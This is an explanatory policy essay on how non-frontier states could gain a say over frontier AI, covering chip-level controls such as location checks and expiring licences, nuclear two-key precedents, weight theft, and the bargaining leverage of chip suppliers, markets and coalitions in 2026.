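Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those ratings don't include the controls in the first two rows of the table, but both rely on existing technology.

| Control | State of the technology |
|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | Available now |
| A decryption key divided among several holders | Available now |
| Checks on a chip's location | Possible soon with software |
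| Off-switches inside chips and remote disablement | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG checks on what chips are doing | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Speculative, with no prototype |

Location checks measure how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a fast answer proves that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that such checks could be in place in about a year. The checks wouldn't stop a government from using the chips, but they could reveal that it had moved them out of a shared data centre.

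The stronger controls will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate that counters that measure a chip's calculations would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies began at the end of 2026, the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that many existing chips can't be upgraded to include licences or location checks. A company could combine these older chips with newer ones to exceed a training limit without the regulator noticing.

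Nobody yet knows whether the protection would survive attacks by a government that possessed the chips. Ansari thinks a state could break into individual chips in a laboratory, but that breaking into thousands would be impractical. A hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing is a greater danger because it could affect an entire production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a checking processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Other countries could then trust the system as long as the blocs didn't collude. If the United States and China led the blocs, India would still have to worry about a secret deal between them.

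Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the capability for an off-switch still has to be built, according to openparliament.ca. He meant the laws and institutions as well as the technology.

### Missiles with two keys

The United States and its allies have tried sharing physical control over nuclear weapons. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. British crews operated them and Americans looked after the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational*. A launch required a British officer and an American officer to each turn a key. Under this two-of-two rule, either government could block a launch.

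Britain had a real veto, but only over those 60 missiles. The United States could still launch weapons based elsewhere without British consent. It also soon stopped needing the Thors because it had new missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from American soil. In May 1962 it announced it would end support for them in 1964, and Britain ended the programme at about the same time, according to Atomic Archive's *PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile*. A country that hosts data centres for an AI project could similarly lose its leverage once the leader had built enough at home.

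In 1963 the Kennedy administration promoted the Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 ships with 200 nuclear missiles that NATO countries would own together and run with multinational crews. It hoped to give West Germany and other allies a part in nuclear defence without them having to build their own bombs. Allies would have helped pay for the missiles, but the United States would have kept a veto over firing them. Allies would also have gained no control over the rest of the American arsenal.

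France opposed the fleet, Britain was reluctant, and the Soviet Union objected to any German role. President Johnson stopped pushing for the fleet at the end of 1964.

NATO instead created the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. Allied defence ministers use it to discuss nuclear policy and plans, but the American president still decides whether to use American weapons. The allies gained some influence, for example over NATO's 1969 guidelines on when it might use nuclear weapons first. The group still exists, probably in part because the United States gives up so little control through it. Founders of an AI project who asked for shared keys might likewise get only a consultative committee.

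### Seizure, copies, blackmail and delay

If the US government broke with its partners, it could send soldiers into a shared data centre and cut the line to any foreign switch. A switch that sends a stop signal would then be useless. An expiring licence avoids this problem, because cutting the line also stops new licences from arriving. The United States has used a similar idea since the 1960s, when it began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe so that nobody who seized one could easily use it.

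Those locks protected American weapons on other countries' territory, and the United States designed them itself. Other states would want to restrict chips on American territory, many of them designed by American companies. They would need their own experts to examine the design and inspect the factories, because the host might know a way around the lock.

They would also need to check that the lock was on the real chips. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to fool inspectors. A host government could prepare a much better deception, so inspectors from the other members should count the equipment and also test it while it is running.

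Copies of the weights are harder to control than data centres. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing weights. In a joint project, one of the governments providing that help might steal them itself. Aarne and Petrie note that compromising a single device might be enough to get a model out. Once a copy is stolen, dividing the key to the official copy would not stop the thief from using it, but controls on chips could still help, because the stolen model needs chips to run.

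A government could use its control for blackmail, as it could with a vote on lifting a pause. Physical controls would also allow something worse, because a state that had secretly bypassed the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to renew permission for everyone else's to run. It would then have the only unrestricted chips, and a rule meant to protect weaker states would have disabled theirs. Letting a majority approve renewals would prevent this, but the state with the secret bypass would still have an advantage.

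A shutdown may also come too late, because it can't recall model copies that have already left the data centre or undo a cyberattack. With three-month licences, a host that seized a data centre just after a renewal could train or run models there for almost three months. Weekly licences would shorten this to a few days, but they would give any group able to block a renewal a chance to make demands every week.

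Short licences would suit chips that train new frontier models, and much longer ones would suit chips that run approved models in hospitals and businesses. Each large training run could also require new signatures before it started. Four of nine approvers could then prevent a dangerous run by not signing, whereas an off-switch would require them to notice the danger and act before the host did. To know when to refuse, they would still need test results they trusted.

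## What could make the leading states share decisions

Almost every arrangement described so far, from a seat on a council to a lock inside a chip, would need the agreement of the United States or China. Neither has offered other countries a binding say over its frontier AI. To get one, non-frontier states would have to offer the leaders something they want or threaten to withhold it. A few rich countries have most of the bargaining power, and in their joint statements in 2026 they asked for safety tests and common standards but not for a vote.

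### Chips and the machines that make them

ASML is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Germany's Zeiss makes the machines' mirrors. Japan supplies chemicals and other equipment, South Korea makes most of the fast memory that AI chips use, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. In the plan Forethought published, MacAskill suggests that the essential suppliers could threaten to stop supplying the United States, or to supply China instead.

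If ASML stopped delivering chipmaking machines, American data centres would keep their chips, and factories would keep using the machines they had already installed. The shortage would appear a year or more later, when chipmakers needed machines for new factories. Withholding spare parts and repairs would disrupt production sooner. A South Korean embargo on memory could delay new AI chips within months, although the American company Micron also makes some of this memory. Neither embargo would stop a training run that had already started.

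A Dutch embargo would do serious harm to the Netherlands too. ASML would lose sales, and the US government could stop it from building any machines, because their light source comes from ASML's factory in San Diego. The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence. For these reasons, Washington would probably doubt that the Dutch would carry out an embargo alone.

Japan tried this kind of pressure in 2019. During a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. Korean factories kept running, while companies found other suppliers and made more of the chemicals at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new Korean government proposed a settlement. Replacing ASML would take far longer than replacing a chemical, but any embargo gives the customer a reason to start developing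 alternatives.

MacAskill also describes a friendlier way for suppliers to use the same position. They could give the United States priority for the best chips, promise it a certain number, and expand production. The Netherlands could offer a ten-year contract under which deliveries slow if the United States overrides a vote in the joint project. Washington might find this penalty easier to believe than the threat of an embargo, because both governments would have agreed on it in advance.

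This leverage lasts until the leaders can replace their suppliers. Taiwanese and South Korean companies have been building advanced chip factories in the United States, which could weaken their governments' position. Those factories still need Dutch machines, so the Netherlands can probably wait longer to bargain than Taiwan or South Korea can.

### Access to markets

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over frontier models of any group of non-frontier states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters. It can go through these steps:

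1. It asks the company for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk from one of the most capable models, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can tell the company to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

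A company with annual sales of $50 billion would risk a fine of $1.5 billion. But the Commission makes these decisions, and each EU government has only one representative on the board that advises it. The Netherlands, for example, cannot veto a model or order its withdrawal.

The Commission's powers are also limited to the EU market. The Act mostly doesn't regulate research and development until a company offers a model in the EU, so the Commission can't stop a training run in California. It also can't stop the company from using the finished model internally or selling it to Americans.

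Using these powers would also have drawbacks for Europe. Its businesses would lose a model that competitors elsewhere could still use, and a company can withhold a model before the Commission acts, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024. The United States may also retaliate. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

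A wider group would be harder to punish. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to open their markets only to companies that accept safety tests and independent audits. Together these economies produce just under 30% of world GDP, slightly more than the United States. Chad would add almost nothing to that total, but it would give up little by joining and could share in any concession the group won.

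LaForge and Orr ask for safety requirements, but the same group of states could demand decision rights. It could, for example, refuse models from any company whose government ignored a vote to pause a training run. The threat would work only while the company needed foreign customers. If the United States had already forbidden the company to sell its best model abroad, as it did with Mythos in June 2026, a threat not to buy that model would be pointless.

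The EU doesn't seem to want to use its market this way. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

### Researchers, sites and electricity

MacAskill suggests that governments could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. India has many engineers in California, but it couldn't easily enforce a ban on people who already live there, and many would take American citizenship rather than give up their jobs. If they did quit, their families in India would lose the money they send home.

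Hiring researchers back is more realistic, though expensive. Abecassis and colleagues think that good salaries, enough computing power and a responsible project would attract many of them. They also raise the possibility that AI systems could come to match the best human experts at AI research. A leading state with such systems would need few foreign researchers, and India would lose this leverage, so it would do better to bargain over talent now than in five years.

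Data centres need land and electricity, which Norway and the Gulf states can offer. A host government can set conditions before construction starts, but the company can still go elsewhere at that stage. Once the company has built the data centre, it can't move it, so the host's bargaining position improves for a few years. That position weakens again when the chips age and the company has to decide where to put the next ones.

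Offering sites for data centers gives most American allies little leverage. MacAskill notes that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, and that the United States could expand its supply more easily. Chad has plenty of sun and empty land but a tiny electricity grid, so it would need years of investment before it could offer a site.

### Legitimacy

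A government can also withhold its approval, the one kind of leverage Chad has as much of as Germany. It can vote in the UN General Assembly, refuse to recognise a body that two countries run, or decline to help enforce its rules. These steps take few resources, but they work slowly and only on leaders who care what others think.

The United States cared about poor countries' support in the early 1960s, when it shared its satellites partly to win them over from the Soviet Union. It cared less about their support when it came to the seabed treaty, which it still hasn't joined. China may be easier to influence now because it calls for a central UN role in AI governance, and it would look insincere if it rejected a UN body that most poor countries supported.

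Non-frontier states could also serve the leading states as neutral inspectors. The United States would distrust a Chinese inspector's report that a Chinese company had obeyed a training limit, and China would distrust an American inspector's report on an American company. Both might accept a finding by experts from, say, Singapore and Switzerland. After the Korean War, Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia supervised the armistice in a similar way. Their inspections ended in 1956 amid accusations of obstruction, so neutral AI inspectors would need stronger rights of access than the inspectors in Korea had.

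### The threat to build a rival

The most ambitious option for non-frontier states is to build frontier AI themselves. In their November 2025 blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues write that each of these states must otherwise either depend on foreign models, which the United States or China could cut off, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily. Freely available models reduce the risk of being cut off, but Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to restrict these models as they become more dangerous.

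Their case for a joint project rests on how costs behave. The cost of running a model grows with the number of people who use it, whereas training costs the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Ten countries that train one model together can therefore each pay a fraction of what they would pay alone. The blueprint projects these costs for the leading developers, in billions of dollars:

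| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Largest computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These projections may be too low. The blueprint mentions that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026. If the cost of the largest run grew 2.4-fold each year, as the blueprint assumes, it would reach about $38 billion in 2030, or roughly 0.2% of the EU's annual GDP. MacAskill's estimate of $1 trillion by the end of the decade would be about 5%. Europe could afford $38 billion without much difficulty, but $1 trillion would be comparable to a large wartime defence budget.

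In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues count on the EU's five planned AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. If those chips were no better than Nvidia's H100, the five centres would have about half the computing power that tracked American data centres already had in October 2025. They argue that the members don't need to match American spending, because companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral got fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

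A more awkward problem is that the United States could obstruct the project. The blueprint's notes acknowledge that its computing power would in practice come from American chips. Washington could refuse to export them, and the members would have to decide whether to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips in return. MacAskill suggests first buying as many chips as possible and promising to use them only in an international project. The buyers would then have something to contribute, and a start on a rival project if the talks failed.

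He also mentions that a rival could threaten to race faster, cut corners on safety or sell its model weights to China. Non-frontier states would be foolish to do any of these things, since they would endanger their own people. A project to train good models carefully would be a better threat because its members would want to carry it out anyway.

The rival project could be useful without winning, because a member such as India could refuse a bad deal and use a weaker model instead. Airbus gives some reason for optimism. European governments founded it in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers, and in 1992 the United States agreed with them that both sides would limit government support for large aircraft. But that agreement came 22 years after Airbus was founded, and MacAskill's proposal assumes that AGI could arrive much sooner.

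### Would the United States accept limits?

MacAskill gives several reasons why the United States might join his project even if no one threatened it. Other countries would share the cost and secure its supply of chips. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help if the result wouldn't leave the United States completely dominant, and American researchers who distrust a purely national project might be easier to recruit. The project's checks could also protect Americans from anyone in their own government who tried to use AGI to seize power.

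How much these reasons count depends on what American leaders expect from AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, saving money will be a fairly important reason to share. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, they might accept much larger costs, and other countries might make more extreme threats because they fear losing all their power. MacAskill thinks the first belief is more likely, but that a joint project has a better chance under the second.

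MacAskill argues that the threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would still control the vast majority of what happens. If it expected a joint embargo by chip suppliers to cost it $500 billion and saw a 5% chance of one, avoiding that risk would be worth about $25 billion. To avoid it, the United States might give its allies board seats and a share of the contracts. It probably wouldn't give them a veto over a model it considered vital to its security, but his founder rule would let any four allies block deployment. His argument therefore supports the American majority in his design better than it supports the limits on that majority.

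The main counter-argument is that a leader has less reason to share decisions as its advantage grows. It can pay for its own training runs, its AI systems can do more of the research, and its allies fall too far behind to build a credible rival. Abecassis and colleagues, who want other states to build their own models, say that countries in control of frontier AI will have "limited structural incentives" to spread it. A promise to renegotiate later, like the one in Intelsat's first treaty, would do little to constrain such a leader.

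The effect of an embargo also depends on the size of the lead. If the United States is six months ahead of China, a one-year delay could put it behind, but with a three-year lead it would still be ahead. Suppliers therefore have the most power when the race is close, which is also when the US government would most resist giving anyone the right to slow its decisions.

A growing lead doesn't weaken every kind of leverage equally. A leader that trains ever larger models needs more chips, so its dependence on the Dutch company ASML could increase while its need for foreign money and researchers declines. The Netherlands could keep strong leverage for years after India had lost much of its own.

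### What governments asked for in 2026

In the year's largest coalition effort, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026, with the support of leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It asks companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment tests and independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

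The call also invites UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text doesn't mention votes, vetoes or seats. A meeting of states after a model crosses a threshold would give Kenya, a signatory, a right to be consulted. Setting standards would require a decision rule, but the call leaves that for later. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and doesn't specify the thresholds.

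Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also personally prefers an agency of that kind within the UN, but has left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) ("22 countries call for international oversight of AI under human control"). He wants the United States and China to join, and the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown in AI development. If the new institution copied the IAEA's voting rule as well as its inspections, a majority could outvote the United States and China, but neither Støre nor Stubb has publicly proposed that.

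The original signatories included the Netherlands and Germany but not Japan or South Korea, so only half of the chip-supplying countries in MacAskill's founding group took part. India, Chad, Britain and France were also missing. LaForge and Orr write that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. They probably mean this text, which stayed open for new signatures, but it only asks governments to explore such an institution.

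President Emmanuel Macron of France organised a separate Paris Call on 9 November, which seven companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Nothing in the announcement gave a government the right to use the shutdown mechanisms that the companies promised.

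Britain didn't sign the Norwegian and Finnish call, but its prime minister told the UN General Assembly that it would lead work on a global agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) adds that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is considering a law requiring companies to report serious incidents. In November he and his Norwegian counterpart agreed to explore cooperation on computing infrastructure, defence, model testing and international governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* promises "dialogue" on governance but proposes no shared decisions.

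Britain's best asset is its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, some of them before release. But the institute depends on American permission too. Until 11 October, the Trump administration blocked American companies from giving it early access to their models. Britain would find it hard to use a vote on deployment well if Washington could withhold the test results.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, went slightly further in a Chatham House speech, calling for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern AI. He has also discussed an "international technology stability board", according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) ("400 scientists demand international oversight of advanced AI models"). The name resembles the Financial Stability Board, through which governments coordinate financial rules by consensus, with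 no binding decisions. If Solomon has that model in mind, the board would give Canada influence over standards but no power to stop an American company.

| Initiative | What it mainly seeks | Does it ask for decision rights? |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian and Finnish call | Safety tests, standards, incident reports and perhaps a UN institution | No |
| Paris Call | Promises from companies about evaluation, disclosure and shutdown | No |
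| British plans | A global agreement, incident reporting and cooperation on testing | Not so far |
| Canadian plans | Coalitions to build and govern AI, and perhaps a stability board | Possibly among members, but not over the leaders' projects |

Governments may be avoiding the subject because they want the United States to join, and a demand for votes could drive it away. Another explanation, from ECFR, is that most middle powers currently care more about innovation than about governing AI together. ECFR cites Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light regulation. More safety-minded governments may still try to change this. Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

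### Can the middle powers act together?

Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that the right strategy for a middle power depends on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", one of their four scenarios, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the incentive and the ability to restrict access to its best models. A middle power's best protection may then be to control something that American companies can't do without.

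They think a position like ASML's is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. But few countries have one, and creating one takes a long time. They give the example of Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. If cheap models stay close to the frontier, losing access to the best model will hurt less, and a vote on its deployment will be worth less because others will soon offer similar models.

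ECFR puts more weight on building AI jointly. It wants the EU to start a club that shares research and computing power with countries such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan. Outsiders could use the EU's gigafactories if they paid a reasonable contribution and opened their own computing centres in return. Governance could come later. This would make the club easier to start, but by then the countries with the most chips might already have settled who makes the decisions.

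Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) has a more modest aim. It accepts that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but argues that middle powers can together keep a meaningful choice of technology. They could concentrate on industrial AI, where they already have strong manufacturers, instead of trying to build the best general model. This might protect German factories if they lost access to American AI, but it would give Germany little say over how an American company trains the next frontier model.

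The columnist Gideon Rachman is much more doubtful. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Some evidence supports him. Even ECFR, which hopes for a club, says the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest allies. If Washington offers Japan early access to a model in return for leaving a coalition, Japan might well accept.

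These analysts agree that middle powers are weak individually. They disagree mainly about whether these countries will keep falling further behind the frontier, and whether their governments will keep cooperating when one could get a better deal alone. Some events over the next few years would help settle these questions.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a chokepoint gives a state real leverage | The Netherlands gets guaranteed access to models in return for supplying machines | The United States cuts off a key supplier, which keeps delivering anyway |
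| A club can build competitive AI | A joint model stays within about a year of the frontier | Members spend the money on separate national projects |
| A modest joint effort preserves choice | Companies keep working during the next cut-off by switching to members' systems | They stop work until American access returns |
| Dependence will break the coalition | Members make separate deals with Washington | The EU restricts an American model and keeps the restriction despite tariffs |

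Guaranteed access would help the Netherlands, but it wouldn't be a decision right. If an American company, with the US government's agreement, delayed a model because foreign testers objected, that would be a clearer sign that a leading state was ready to share decisions. The company could still ignore the next objection, but foreign governments could then ask the US government to put the practice into a treaty.
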